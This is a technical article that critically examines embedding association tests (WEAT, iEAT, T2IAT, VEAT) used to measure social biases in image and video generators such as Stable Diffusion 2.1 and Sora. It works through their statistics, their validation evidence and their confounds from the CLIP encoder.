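Suppose we have three pictures of flowers and three of insects. The first flower has a mean cosine similarity of 0.61 with the pleasant pictures and 0.53 with the unpleasant ones, so its association score is 0.08. The other two flowers score 0.06 and 0.01, and the insects score 0.03, −0.01 and −0.05.

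The differential association adds up the scores in each target set and subtracts one total from the other:

s(X, Y, A, B) = (0.08 + 0.06 + 0.01) − (0.03 − 0.01 − 0.05) = 0.15 + 0.03 = 0.18

T2IAT subtracts the means instead of the totals, which here gives 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06.

A permutation test then estimates how easily chance could produce a gap this large. The evaluator pools the six pictures, splits them into two groups of three in every possible way and recalculates the differential association for each split. Six pictures allow 20 such splits. Only one of them beats 0.18, the split that swaps the weakest flower (0.01) for the strongest insect (0.03). The p-value is the share of splits with a larger value:

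p = 1/20 = 0.05

WEAT, iEAT and VEAT use this one-sided p, which counts only gaps in the expected direction. T2IAT's test is two-sided, so it also counts that split with its two halves swapped, which would make p 0.10. Large sets have too many splits to check them all, so Wang and colleagues use 1,000 random ones.

The effect size d divides the difference between the two means by a standard deviation. WEAT, iEAT and VEAT use the standard deviation of all the target items together, which in the example is 0.047:

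d = (0.05 + 0.01) / 0.047 ≈ 1.27

Evaluators usually adopt the psychologist Jacob Cohen's conventions, in which 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

This d cannot exceed about 2, because the spread of all the items together grows as the two sets move apart. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), the first draft of the WEAT paper, mentions this limit in a footnote. Wang and colleagues instead divide by what they call the pooled standard deviation. In the usual sense of the term, this reflects only the spread within each set, so the resulting d has no such limit. In the example, the pooled standard deviation is 0.038, which gives a d of 1.58 for the same six pictures. A T2IAT score and a VEAT score can therefore differ even when the data are the same.

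### What d leaves out

If we add 0.10 to all six association scores, every picture becomes closer to the pleasant set, including the insects. But d stays the same, because neither the standard deviation nor the difference between the means changes. *ML-EAT* (2024) notes that two WEAT tests can likewise return effect sizes with the same sign and similar magnitude even though the underlying associations differ. A d of 1.27 could mean that flowers are pleasant and insects unpleasant, or that both are pleasant and flowers more so. An evaluator can distinguish these cases by reporting the mean association scores for flowers and insects alongside d.

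The formulas also hide some of the uncertainty by averaging. Each association score is an average over an attribute set, but the permutation test treats it as a single exact observation. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023) show for word embeddings that metrics built this way can give similar results on data simulated without the bias being measured. They recommend hierarchical Bayesian models, which keep the levels of the data separate and quantify the uncertainty of each estimate. VEAT averages more than WEAT does, because each association score in its two-target tests summarises 60 attribute clips, and each clip is an average of 20 frames.

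### Words and photographs

Caliskan and colleagues used GloVe, a ready-made set of word embeddings computed from 840 billion words of web text. GloVe represents each word with 300 numbers that depend on which other words appear within a ten-word window of it, so words used in similar contexts get similar embeddings. The researchers took their word lists from published IATs and reproduced every result they tried. Flowers were more strongly associated with pleasant words than insects were (d = 1.50, compared with 1.35 in the original study with people), and European American names were more strongly associated with them than African American names were (1.41 compared with 1.17).

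The two numbers in each pair are not directly comparable. In a human IAT, d describes how consistently people differ in their response to two pairings, whereas in WEAT it describes how consistently words differ. Caliskan and colleagues warn against direct comparison for this reason. For men's and women's names with career and family, the human d was 0.72 across about 39,000 people, and the WEAT d was 1.81 across 16 names. This does not mean that the web is more than twice as sexist as the people who took the test. In the 2016 draft, Caliskan and colleagues call WEAT "loosely analogous" to a population-level IAT. They liken it to measuring the average association of everyone who wrote the text, with no way to see how the writers differ or how a result varies between trials.

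Steed and Caliskan adapted the test to images by replacing each word with a photograph. They applied it to two encoders, iGPT and SimCLRv2, trained without labels on the 1.2 million web images in ImageNet. Eight of 15 tests matched the human results. The other seven came from IATs with few pictures, and Steed and Caliskan caution that a non-significant result does not show that bias is absent.

A significant score shows only that one set of pictures is closer to another set. It is evidence about "women" or "science" only if the pictures represent those categories well. This is less of a problem with words, because the word "science" names the category directly, while a photograph of a laboratory also contains a bench, a coat and particular lighting.

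*A study on the distribution of social biases* (Sirotkin, Carballeira and Escudero-Viñolo, 2022) ran 39 iEAT tests on 11 encoders that shared one architecture and one training dataset but were trained by different methods. At a threshold of p < 0.01, an encoder trained to recognise how far a picture had been rotated showed no biases. Encoders trained by contrastive learning, which pulls the embeddings of related images together and pushes others apart, showed between 8 and 12. All the encoders were tested on the same photographs, so the difference in results came from the encoders alone.

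Sirotkin and colleagues also tested an untrained network with random settings and found many biases in it too. For 13 of these, they scrambled the pixels of the target photographs, which destroys every face and object but preserves the overall mix of colours and brightness. Eleven of the 13 biases remained. They suggest that brightness explains some of them, because the pleasant photographs contained brighter pixels, as did the photographs of light-skinned people. *Privacy-preserving Object Detection* (2021) describes a similar result for an untrained object detector, and treats the detector's biases on combinations of race and gender as probable false positives.

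An untrained network is a poor encoder, and a trained one may rely less on brightness. But the result still raises a serious concern about T2IAT and VEAT, which use the same formulas with CLIP, a model trained by contrastive learning. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP may add its own biases. An evaluator could check by repeating a test with scrambled pixels or an untrained encoder and discarding any association that remains. Neither the T2IAT paper nor the VEAT paper reports this control.

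### Two ways to build the attribute sets

T2IAT compares neutral pictures with pictures from edited versions of the same prompt, as in the example of the child studying astronomy. Wang and colleagues generate 10 pictures for each prompt. For tests of pleasantness, they append pleasant or unpleasant words instead of swapping in male or female ones. Each neutral picture gets an association score against the edited versions of its own subject:

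Asc(x) = mean cos(x, pictures from X's prompts with A) − mean cos(x, pictures from X's prompts with B)

VEAT generates the attribute clips separately. Its pleasant set comes from prompts such as "A video of love" and "A video of heaven", and its unpleasant set from words such as "filth" and "murder". VEAT compares every target, from an insect to a woman's face, with the same two sets.

T2IAT's design controls for subject matter. It compares images of a scientist from a gender-neutral prompt with images of male and female scientists. All three sets probably show a laboratory in the background, so its effect on the score largely cancels out. VEAT compares a face on a grey background with depictions of heaven and filth, which have little in common with it, so a small similarity in colour or lighting could shift the score.

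T2IAT's control means that X and Y are no longer compared with the same images. If a generator responds to unpleasant words by putting dark-skinned people in far grimmer scenes than light-skinned people, its neutral portraits of dark-skinned people will look very unlike their unpleasant versions, which raises their measured association with pleasantness. A generator that treats dark-skinned people worse could therefore appear to favour them. This problem is more acute for pleasantness than for gender, because "woman" and "man" change a scientist's picture in a fairly predictable way, unlike "grief" and "poison".

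VEAT also needs a single embedding for each clip. If f₁ to f₂₀ are the CLIP embeddings of its 20 frames, one from every quarter of a second, the clip's embedding is their mean:

E = (f₁ + f₂ + … + f₂₀) / 20

The mean does not depend on the order of the frames. A clip of someone sitting down has the same embedding as the reversed clip, which shows the person standing up. VEAT in this form therefore measures what a clip looks like on average, and could miss a stereotype about who does what to whom. This matters little for faces on a grey background, which barely move, but the test then makes little use of Sora's ability to generate video.

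### Results for pleasantness

Wang and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 2.1, an open model from 2022. Sun and colleagues tested the original version of Sora. Sora had no public API, so they entered prompts by hand and downloaded 3,660 clips, in 122 sets of 30. The table shows the three comparisons that all the studies except iEAT share. A positive d means that the first group is more associated with pleasantness. The sizes of d are not comparable between columns.

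| Comparison | People (IAT) | Words (WEAT) | Stable Diffusion 2.1 (T2IAT) | Sora (VEAT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects | 1.35 | 1.50 | 1.49 | 1.54 |
| Musical instruments and weapons | 1.66 | 1.53 | 0.53 (p = 0.118) | 1.18 |
| European American and African American names | 1.17 | 1.41 | 0.32 (p = 0.270) | 1.04 |

VEAT reproduced all three human results. T2IAT clearly reproduced only the first, although the other two pointed in the expected direction. Its failure on musical instruments and weapons is a bad sign for T2IAT as a measure, because there is hardly any doubt that instruments should be more strongly associated with pleasantness. Wang and colleagues nevertheless describe that association as much stronger for instruments, which a p-value of 0.118 does not support.

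The p-value of 0.118 is puzzling because the test should have had 250 pictures on each side, with 25 instruments, 25 weapons and 10 pictures of each. A d of 0.53 from 250 independent pictures a side would have a p-value far below 0.001, and 0.118 is about what 18 a side would produce. The test of careers and family with male and female attributes had a slightly larger d of 0.64 and a p-value below 0.001, although it used only eight words a side. The two tests probably shuffled different units, such as prompts in one and pictures in the other. This is a reason not to treat T2IAT's significant and non-significant results as a reliable ranking of biases.

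Dividing by the spread also has a large effect. T2IAT's raw difference was 0.033 both for flowers over insects and for straight over gay people, but d was 1.49 in one case and 1.11 in the other. The raw gender difference between science and arts (0.019) was larger than the raw pleasantness difference between instruments and weapons (0.015), but its d was much smaller (0.19 against 0.53). A generator that produces varied pictures for a prompt will get a lower d than one that produces similar ones, even if the raw difference is the same.

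T2IAT's most surprising result is that light skin was *less* associated with pleasantness than dark skin (d = −1.24, p = 0.019). Human IATs usually show the opposite, as does T2IAT's own (non-significant) result for names. Stable Diffusion 2.1 may have drawn dark-skinned people in more pleasant ways, but the result could also come from unpleasant words in the edited prompts changing the pictures of dark-skinned people more, or from brightness and other low-level features. Someone would have to look at the pictures to distinguish these explanations, because the score alone cannot.

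The test of religion shows how much a score depends on the items chosen. T2IAT found almost no difference between Judaism and Christianity (d = −0.10, p = 0.442). Its prompts for Judaism included "synagogue" and "torah", and those for Christianity "church" and "bible", so much of the test compares buildings and books. The null result is therefore weak evidence about how the generator depicts Jewish people. The high score for straight over gay people is also hard to interpret. Sexual orientation was rarely visible in the pictures that Dai and colleagues requested from a newer generator, so the difference may come from whatever symbols or settings the word "gay" adds to a picture.

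VEAT gave more consistent results for race. Sun and colleagues used names in one test and the words "European American" and "African American" in another. European Americans were more associated with pleasantness than African Americans in both, with d = 1.04 for the names and 1.13 for the words. Women were more associated with pleasantness than men (d = 1.07), which fits the survey finding that people see women as warmer.

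Combining race and gender changes the picture:

| More pleasant group | Less pleasant group | d |
|---|---|---|
| European American men | African American men | 1.41 |
| African American women | European American men | 1.35 |
| European American women | European American men | 1.15 |
| African American women | European American women | 0.24 (p = 0.351) |

The racial gap is large among men, but among women it is small and runs the other way. A single race score of 1.13 therefore hides the main finding, that African American men differ markedly from the other three groups. The score also depends on how many men and women Sora generated when the prompt named only a race.

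The names test and the explicit test also use different numbers of prompts, which complicates comparing them. Sun and colleagues generated three clips for each of 10 names in the first, but 30 clips from a single prompt for each group, such as "a man" or "an African American woman", in the second. The spread in the explicit test therefore reflects only Sora's random variation on one wording. A different neutral wording might shift all 30 clips together, and neither the p-value nor d would reflect that possibility.

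Both papers describe superseded models. Stability AI followed Stable Diffusion 2.1 with Stable Diffusion XL and the Stable Diffusion 3 series, and studies from 2026 test generators such as GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2. OpenAI followed Sora with Sora 2, which adds sound. Sun and colleagues say their framework still applies to Sora 2, but CLIP cannot encode speech or music, so an evaluator would need another encoder to include them. Newer generators could score quite differently, so the pleasantness scores are best read as a demonstration of the tests.

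### One target at a time

Many questions about generators have no natural second target. An evaluator may want to know whether clips of nurses resemble clips of women more than clips of men, without also comparing nurses with engineers. Caliskan and colleagues used a single-word version of WEAT to compare occupations with employment statistics. Wang and colleagues similarly report the plain association score for an occupation, using 100 neutral, 100 masculine and 100 feminine pictures.

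The single-category version of VEAT, SC-VEAT, adds up the association scores of one target set. Sun and colleagues define its effect size, d, as the mean score divided by the standard deviation across the set. The scores of the three flowers in the earlier example have a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.036, so d is about 1.39. Unlike VEAT's d, this d can exceed 2, because no second group contributes to the spread. A score of 1 therefore means different things in SC-VEAT and VEAT, although Sun and colleagues call both scores "Cohen's d" and judge them by the same thresholds.

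The significance test for SC-VEAT does not work as Sun and colleagues describe it. They suggest "permuting the elements in X", but the clips have the same total in any order (0.08 + 0.06 + 0.01 is always 0.15), so every permutation would tie with the observed value. A workable test would shuffle the clips between the two attribute sets, for example by relabelling some clips of men as clips of women, and recalculate the total each time. Their code may do this, but an evaluator who followed the text would get no usable p-value.

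SC-VEAT is still a relative measure. A positive score for nurses could mean that the nurse clips look very much like clips of women, or that they look little like clips of either gender but slightly more like clips of women.

### Which objections to the human test still apply?

The most damaging objection to the IAT as a test of individuals is that a person's score changes between sessions. People can repeat the test only a limited number of times, but an evaluator can reduce random error by requesting hundreds of pictures from a generator. In people, a low retest correlation could reflect either noise or a real change of attitude. This ambiguity doesn't arise with a generator, which stays the same between sessions unless its developer updates it.

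*I-CARE* (2026) studies "unlearning", in which developers try to remove a concept from a trained generator. It uses a comparison based on iEAT to test whether associations between attributes change as a side effect. It averages the embeddings across seeds before comparing them, which reduces noise but discards the variation an evaluator would need to judge how repeatable the result is.

Faking is also much less of a concern with generators than with people, who can slow down on purpose when they realise what the IAT measures. A generator has no reputation to protect and does not try to hide an attitude. A developer could still train a model to do well on a published list of prompts, so evaluators would be wise to keep some prompts private.

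Critics of the IAT ask why anyone should use it when a questionnaire is cheaper and predicts behaviour better. That objection doesn't apply in its original form to an image generator, which has no self-report to compare with. But the main reason for using an indirect test doesn't apply either, because a generator's pictures, unlike a person's attitudes, can be inspected directly. The alternative to T2IAT is to have a person look at the pictures and count, so an association score is useful only if it finds something that counting misses.

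The objection that sorting speed reflects more than associations also applies, in a different form, to scores for generated images and video. People's sorting speed partly reflects the time they lose switching between rules. A generator's score can partly reflect the brightness, backgrounds and clothing in its pictures, because CLIP responds to all of them. Sun and colleagues themselves found that a doctor's clothing can mask an association with gender. T2IAT and VEAT could also agree only because they share CLIP's errors, like Schimmack's two thermometers in direct sunlight.

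The complaint that the IAT only compares groups applies fully to versions of the test for models, as *ML-EAT* shows. So does the complaint that some items fit more than one category. T2IAT's list of weapons includes "club", which is also a place to dance, and "family" is a target in one test and a pleasant word in others. A person taking an IAT can tell from the category labels which meaning to use, but a generator receives only the prompt.

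The meaning of "implicit" is even less clear for a generator than for a person. Among people, the word has referred to associations outside awareness and, more recently, to associations that people reveal unintentionally. Neither sense fits a generator, since nobody attributes awareness or intentions to it. Wang and colleagues use the word for associations that appear although the prompt did not request them. This definition is clear and useful, but it describes the prompt, and the IAT's findings about unconscious or automatic attitudes do not support it. "Unrequested association" would be a better name for what T2IAT measures. The training data do not supply a separate implicit component either. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) argues that WEAT scores reflect explicit and implicit bias jointly, since text contains both the opinions people state openly and the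 associations they reveal in passing. Captions and photographs presumably contain both as well.

The link to outcomes is also harder to establish for a generator. IAT researchers can test someone and then observe how the same person treats others. A generator's pictures are already its behaviour, and any further harm occurs in the people who see them. People who watch a Sora clip never see its embedding, so to show that VEAT's race score of 1.13 matters, an evaluator would need evidence that viewers can see the difference that CLIP registers, and that seeing it changes what they believe or do.

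## Do association scores track what the images show?

The papers that introduced T2IAT and VEAT offer two kinds of evidence that the scores reflect what the images show. The tests recover associations that hardly anyone disputes, and their results broadly match the judgments of people who looked at the output. Most of this evidence concerns the direction of an association, and much less of it concerns the size. None of it covers the pleasantness scores for race and gender.

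### Recovering known results

A test with a known answer catches gross errors. If insects scored as more pleasant than flowers, an evaluator would suspect the prompts, the encoder or the code. Both T2IAT and VEAT pass this check, but passing rules out only faults that would have made them fail. A program that measured only brightness could pass too if it replaced CLIP, because flowers in sunlight would probably come out closer to pictures of "heaven" than insects on dark soil would. This is a realistic worry, since Sirotkin and colleagues found that the pleasant photographs in the earlier image test were brighter than the unpleasant ones.

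Musical instruments and weapons make a harder test, because both are mostly objects of wood and metal. VEAT passed it, but T2IAT's result was not significant (p = 0.118). T2IAT's design may partly explain this. It compares a picture generated from a neutral "gun" prompt with pictures generated from "gun" plus pleasant or unpleasant words. All three show a gun, so much of what makes a gun unpleasant cancels out. This control removes irrelevant backgrounds, but it can also remove part of the association the evaluator wants to measure.

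Checking for known results also stops distinguishing between models once every model passes. *RPAM* (Hodel, West and Caliskan, 2026) tested a new association measure for language models that uses next-word probabilities instead of cosines. (Caliskan also worked on WEAT and VEAT.) The measure recovered all ten classic WEAT associations in all three models tested, but its correlation with people's ratings of word similarity was 0.78 for one model and 0.57 for another.

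Hodel and colleagues therefore give more weight to item-by-item comparisons. They used 399 words that people had rated for pleasantness, and the measure's scores correlated with those ratings at between 0.67 and 0.71. An equivalent test for a generator would correlate people's ratings of several hundred individual pictures with the pictures' association scores. Neither the T2IAT paper nor the VEAT paper reports such a test.

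### What three students saw

Wang and colleagues compared T2IAT with human judgement on a small scale. Three university students looked at 20 pictures from neutral prompts for each concept and chose which attribute fitted each picture better, pleasant or unpleasant for objects and male or female for people. The students linked 90% of the instrument pictures with pleasantness but only 5% of the weapon pictures, a gap of 0.85. The table shows these gaps alongside T2IAT's results.

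| Comparison | Gap between students' choices | T2IAT raw difference | T2IAT d | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects | 0.85 | 0.033 | 1.49 | < 0.001 |
| Instruments and weapons | 0.85 | 0.015 | 0.53 | 0.118 |
| Science and arts | 0.45 | 0.019 | 0.19 | 0.200 |
| Careers and family | 0.35 | 0.026 | 0.64 | < 0.001 |

The students' judgments and the T2IAT scores agree in direction on all four tests, but not in size. The students saw equal gaps for the two pairs of objects, whereas d was almost three times as large for flowers and insects as for the other pair. On the two gender tests, the students saw a wider gap for science and arts, but the T2IAT score was higher for careers and family.

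The science result is the most worrying. Wang and colleagues concluded from their p-value of 0.200 that the generator lacks the familiar bias linking science with men. But the students chose "male" for 75% of the science pictures and 30% of the arts pictures. If the pictures were independent, chance would produce a gap that wide about once in 100 tries. T2IAT probably missed a difference that people could see, though 20 pictures on each side is a small sample.

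Wang and colleagues report a Kendall's tau of 0.55 between the students' choices and the association scores. Kendall's tau compares two rankings and runs from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order). They appear to have ranked the eight concepts, which form 28 pairs. A tau of 0.55 would then mean the two rankings agreed on 21 pairs and disagreed on 6, with one tie. With only eight concepts, such a result has a p-value slightly above 0.05.

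This ranking also mixes two scales by comparing how pleasant flowers are with how male science is, and it is unclear what agreement on that comparison would mean. The published ratings leave out half of T2IAT's tests, including the one with the surprising result that light skin was less associated with pleasantness than dark skin.

### A correlation of 0.91 from ten themes

VEAT's main validation looks much stronger. Sun and colleagues chose ten themes from OASIS, a collection of photographs that people had rated for pleasantness, and generated 30 clips of each theme with Sora. They then used the single-category version of the test to calculate how strongly each set of clips was associated with pleasantness. The scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.91.

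| Theme | Human rating | VEAT score (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Lake | 6.41 | 0.47 |
| Beach | 6.37 | 0.49 |
| Fireworks | 6.27 | 0.40 |
| Rainbow | 6.26 | 0.50 |
| Penguin | 6.21 | 0.09 |
| Animal carcass | 1.62 | −0.53 |
| Garbage dump | 1.60 | −0.55 |
| Fire | 1.47 | −0.29 |
| Tumor | 1.40 | −0.23 |
| War | 1.39 | −0.93 |

The ten themes come from the two ends of the scale, with none between 1.62 and 6.21. A correlation across two distant clusters mostly reflects the distance between them. Recalculated from the published table, the correlation is about 0.67 within the five pleasant themes and about 0.04 within the five unpleasant ones. Removing a single theme, penguins, lowers the 0.67 to 0.28.

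The samples are tiny, and the ratings within each group differ by less than a quarter of a point, so even a good measure might produce these low correlations. Still, they show that the 0.91 contains almost no information about whether VEAT can rank themes within either group. The correlation with VEAT's scores is still 0.91 if we replace each human rating with 1 for pleasant or 0 for unpleasant.

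The exceptions suggest that VEAT may measure resemblance to particular scenes, which often but not always goes with pleasantness. People rated penguins and rainbows almost equally, but rainbows scored 0.50 and penguins 0.09. War and tumors also had nearly equal ratings, but war scored −0.93 and tumors −0.23. VEAT's pleasant clips include "heaven" and its unpleasant ones include "murder" and "crash". Clips of heaven probably contain a lot of sky and light, as do clips of rainbows and lakes, while a war scene probably looks more like a crash than a tumor does.

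A better test would include dull themes from the middle of the scale and ask people to rate Sora's clips. The OASIS ratings describe photographs, and Sora may depict a theme more or less pleasantly than the photographs do. The test would also need to include faces, because results for lakes and wars may not hold for faces on a grey background. Sora's clips of European Americans scored as more pleasant than its clips of African Americans (d = 1.13), but nobody in the study rated how pleasant those faces looked.

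### Counting men in the clips

Sun and colleagues also asked annotators to count the men and the European Americans in each set of occupation and award clips, then checked whether the direction of each VEAT score matched the count. For instance, a set with more men should have a positive gender score. They report that the directions matched for the occupations and awards with significant biases.

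This test is lenient because it ignores the size of the imbalance. A set with 16 men out of 30 and a set with 30 men would both count as successes if their scores were positive. Limiting the claim to significant biases also leaves out the most important failure, where people see an obvious imbalance but the score is near zero.

A second check used more natural prompts, such as a lawyer eating lunch or a pilot talking to air traffic control. Three annotators judged each of 30 new clips, which covered four occupations and two awards. For the targets that VEAT had linked with European Americans, over 90% of the new clips matched the expected association. The annotators agreed closely about race and perfectly about gender. These results are good evidence that Sora's defaults carry over to realistic scenes, but we can learn little about VEAT from them because Sun and colleagues report no VEAT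 scores for the new clips.

### The doctor who scored as neither

An appendix to the VEAT paper describes a kind of failure that the direction check leaves out. Annotators saw men in more than 27 of the 30 clips of doctors, but the gender score for doctors was d = −0.04, a negligible lean towards women. (The paper's discussion places doctors between 0 and 0.5, which does not match this figure.) Annotators also saw men in more than 27 of the 30 clips for both engineers and software developers, but the scores for these occupations were only small to medium.

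Sun and colleagues blame occupational clothing. An invented example with two-number embeddings shows how clothing could hide a difference in gender. Let the first number describe the face (1 for a man, −1 for a woman) and the second the clothing (1 for light, −1 for dark). Suppose the clips of men happen to show dark clothes and the clips of women light ones:

man = (1, −1), woman = (−1, 1), doctor = (1, 1)

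The doctor is a man in a white coat. His face matches the clips of men and his coat matches the clips of women. The cosine is 0 in both cases, so his association score is also 0.

To remove this confound, Sun and colleagues generated new attribute clips from prompts for "a male doctor" and "a female doctor". In the example, these clips would be (1, 1) and (−1, 1). Everyone in them wears a white coat, so only the face distinguishes the two attribute sets. The doctor's cosine is 1 with the male doctor clip and 0 with the female doctor clip, so his association score rises from 0 to 1. In the real test, d rose from −0.04 to above 0.8 (p < 0.01).

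With this repair, VEAT closely resembles T2IAT, which always compares a neutral prompt with edited versions of the same prompt. The improvement is good evidence for that part of T2IAT's design, at least for gender. It is also evidence against VEAT's main occupation results, because those use the plain clips of men and women, which failed for doctors.

The repair gives the analyst a lot of freedom, because the same 30 clips of doctors can show a negligible association or a large one depending on the attribute prompts. Both versions are easy to defend, so a company could report the negligible association and a critic the large one. Sun and colleagues tried the repair on three occupations after the scores had failed to match the counts, and they give the new result only for doctors. If evaluators repair a score only when it conflicts with a count, the two will end up matching no matter how poor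 the original score was. It would be safer to choose one version in advance, apply it to every occupation and report the other alongside it.

The choice also depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. Clothing is a confound if the evaluator is measuring the gender of the people in the clips, but it is part of the result if the stereotype is defined as "clips of nurses look feminine". In that case, the repair would remove some of what the evaluator wants to measure. Without a settled definition, an evaluator can't decide which of the two scores is right.

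### How large is a large d?

Both papers follow Cohen in describing scores above 0.8 as large. But Cohen's d normally uses the spread *within* each group, whereas VEAT's uses the spread of both sets together. If D is the difference between the means and w is the standard deviation within each set, then for two sets of equal size

d = D / √(w² + D²/4)

The square root cannot be smaller than D/2, hence the limit of 2 on VEAT's d, which Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings*, prove formally. We can rearrange the formula to convert a VEAT score to the usual scale:

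usual d = d / √(1 − d²/4)

For flowers and insects, this gives 1.54 / √(1 − 0.593), or about 2.4.

| VEAT's d | d on the usual within-group scale |
|---|---|
| 0.24 (African American and European American women) | 0.24 |
| 0.80 (threshold for "large") | 0.87 |
| 1.13 (European Americans and African Americans) | 1.37 |
| 1.54 (flowers and insects) | 2.41 |
| 1.90 | 6.08 |

The labels are nearly right for low scores but become more misleading as scores rise. A score of 1.54 looks about twice the threshold for a large effect, but on the usual scale it is almost three times the threshold. T2IAT's description suggests that it uses the within-group standard deviation. If so, its score of 1.49 for flowers and insects needs no conversion, and the separation in Stable Diffusion's pictures is much smaller than in Sora's clips, even though 1.49 and 1.54 look almost the same.

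The limit also weakens the claim that VEAT reproduces the *magnitude* of earlier results. WEAT, which uses the same formula, gave 1.50 for flowers and insects. Once two sets are well separated, separating them further hardly changes the bounded score. Doubling the usual d from 2 to 4 raises the bounded version only from 1.41 to 1.79. Any two tests that clearly distinguish flowers from insects will therefore get similar scores.

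A more serious problem is that d rises when a generator's pictures are uniform, so it can rank two generators in the wrong order. One generator might produce nearly identical portraits, with a standard deviation of only 0.001 in the association scores within each group. If the groups' mean scores differ by 0.001, d is 0.89, which counts as large. A second generator might produce varied portraits, with a standard deviation of 0.02 within each group and a difference of 0.01 between the means. Its d is 0.49, which counts as small, although the difference between its groups is ten times as large.

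The most extreme case is a test with one item in each target set. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, point out that the effect size d is then always 2 or −2, however small the difference between the two items' scores. If two pictures score 0.0300 and 0.0301, the standard deviation is 0.00005, so a difference of 0.0001 gives the maximum effect size.

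T2IAT's published results show a milder version of this. The raw differences were almost the same size, −0.025 for light and dark skin and 0.026 for careers and family, but the values of d were −1.24 and 0.64. One likely reason is that the skin test used close variants such as "light-skinned man" and "light-skinned boy", whereas the careers test used words as different as "salary" and "executive". More varied prompts produce more varied pictures, which lowers d.

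Averaging can also raise d. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak note that averages vary less than the individual values behind them, so dividing by the standard deviation of averages makes an effect look larger. Suppose individual cosines vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.08, the value they observed for neutral words, and that two target sets differ by 0.02. Then d would be about 0.49 with 8 items in each attribute set and about 0.87 with 30, the number used in VEAT. Generating more attribute clips would turn a small association into a large one. Real cosines are not independent, so the increase is probably smaller in practice.

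d can reasonably be defended as a measure of how cleanly the instrument separates two sets of pictures. More attribute clips reduce noise, so the separation does become cleaner. This is useful for detecting an association, but d does not measure how strong a stereotype is or how noticeable it would be to a viewer. An evaluator comparing generators should also report the raw difference and the spread within each set. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak recommend neutral control words for a similar purpose. With a generator, an evaluator could compare chairs with tables to learn what scores arise when there is no stereotype.

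### Associations that belong to CLIP

Any stereotypes that CLIP has learned will also affect these scores. Suppose a generator depicts light-skinned and dark-skinned people in the same way, with the same expressions, clothes and lighting, but CLIP places every dark-skinned face 0.01 closer to the unpleasant clips. If the standard deviation within each group is also 0.01, VEAT's d will be 0.89, and the evaluator would report a large racial bias that the generator doesn't have.

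Neither the T2IAT paper nor the VEAT paper measures how much CLIP contributes to the association scores. Generating more videos would not reduce CLIP's error, because the error would be the same on all of them. The human counts can confirm that a video shows a man, but not that one man's face looks less pleasant than another's.

CLIP could also contribute to one of VEAT's most impressive results. Across 17 occupations, the gender scores had a correlation of 0.93 with the percentage of men in each occupation in the United States. Sun and colleagues interpret this as a sign that Sora mirrors the labour market. But CLIP may have learned from captioned photographs to associate hard hats with men and classrooms with women. Clothes and props could then produce some of the correlation, whoever appeared in the clips. The score for doctors did not reflect the gender of the people shown. It was close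 to zero, although men made up over 90% of Sora's doctors and about 63% of American doctors.

An evaluator could measure CLIP's contribution with pictures whose content is known. For example, they could collect real photographs of 50 male and 50 female doctors in similar clothes and poses, and calculate their gender score as if they came from a generator. If the score clearly differed from zero, the difference would have to come from CLIP or from the attribute clips. For pleasantness, the evaluator could use portraits that raters had matched for expression and attractiveness. Repeating the analysis with a differently trained encoder would also help, although encoders trained on similar web pictures may share the same stereotypes.

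### Objections to the formula itself

Researchers have debated the mathematics of WEAT since 2019, and some of their objections also apply to T2IAT and VEAT because both use its formulas.

Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that WEAT can find a bias where the training text has none, because the cosine ignores the length of an embedding. In some kinds of word embedding, including GloVe, frequent words have systematically different lengths from rare ones. Take a word w of length 2 that occurs equally often with x and y, so that its inner product with each is 6. (The inner product is the cosine before dividing by the lengths.) If x has length 4 and y has length 5, the cosines are

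cos(w, x) = 6 / (2 × 4) = 0.75

cos(w, y) = 6 / (2 × 5) = 0.60

WEAT would link w with x, although the text favours neither. *Regional Negative Bias in Word Embeddings Predicts Racial Animus* (2022), a study of American regions, reports that embedding bias is linked to racial animus only through how often the names appear, which suggests that frequency matters in practice.

An early draft of *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* (Schröder, Schulz and colleagues, 2021) replies that this objection defines bias by how often words occur together rather than by what happens when people use the embeddings. Some applications, such as grouping similar documents, use cosines directly, so a skew in the cosines matters there. This reply is fair but limited. The objection is even weaker for generators, because the proof covers a family of word embeddings that does not include CLIP.

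The second objection is that the result can depend on which attribute words are chosen. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that "door" was more male than "curtain" when the attributes were "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they were "man" and "woman". WEAT gave p = 0 both times, but this p-value has no real meaning because two target words can be split in only two ways. The obvious reply is that the test shouldn't be run with single words, and Hodel and colleagues require at least eight for each attribute so that the set represents the concept. VEAT's sets of 30 clips meet such a requirement only formally when all 30 come from one prompt, as in the tests that name race or gender explicitly.

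Schröder and colleagues raise the opposite concern, that d can be low when an association is strong. They calculated gender scores in the language model DistilBERT for a shorter and a longer list of job titles. The shorter list separated stereotypically male and female jobs more clearly but had the lower d. In a more extreme example in the 2021 draft, d falls from 1.73 to −0.09 when more strongly stereotyped jobs replace milder ones. That example must contain an error, because when every job in one set scores higher than every job in the other, the difference between the means is positive, and so is d.

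A single outlier can make the effect size d small even when two sets of scores do not overlap. Suppose every clip in one set of 30 scores higher than every clip in another set of 30. If 29 of the higher-scoring clips are only just above the other set and one is far above it, that one clip inflates the standard deviation, and d can be as low as 0.26. A plot of the individual scores would show the problem.

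Raw association scores also have a scale problem. Schröder and colleagues prove that an item's largest possible score equals the length of the difference between the average embeddings of the two attribute sets. This affects T2IAT's claim that Stable Diffusion amplifies stereotypes. Wang and colleagues compared the gender scores of text prompts with those of the resulting pictures, and the score for computer programmers went from −0.0039 to 0.0186. But if CLIP places the male and female prompts closer together than the male and female pictures, the pictures will have larger scores even when the lean is equally strong. For example, the same lean would score 0.004 if the difference had length 0.1, and 0.02 if it had length 0.5. The change of sign for programmers needs another explanation, but the size of the change can't be interpreted without both lengths. Dividing each score by the appropriate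 length, as the 2021 draft proposes, would fix this.

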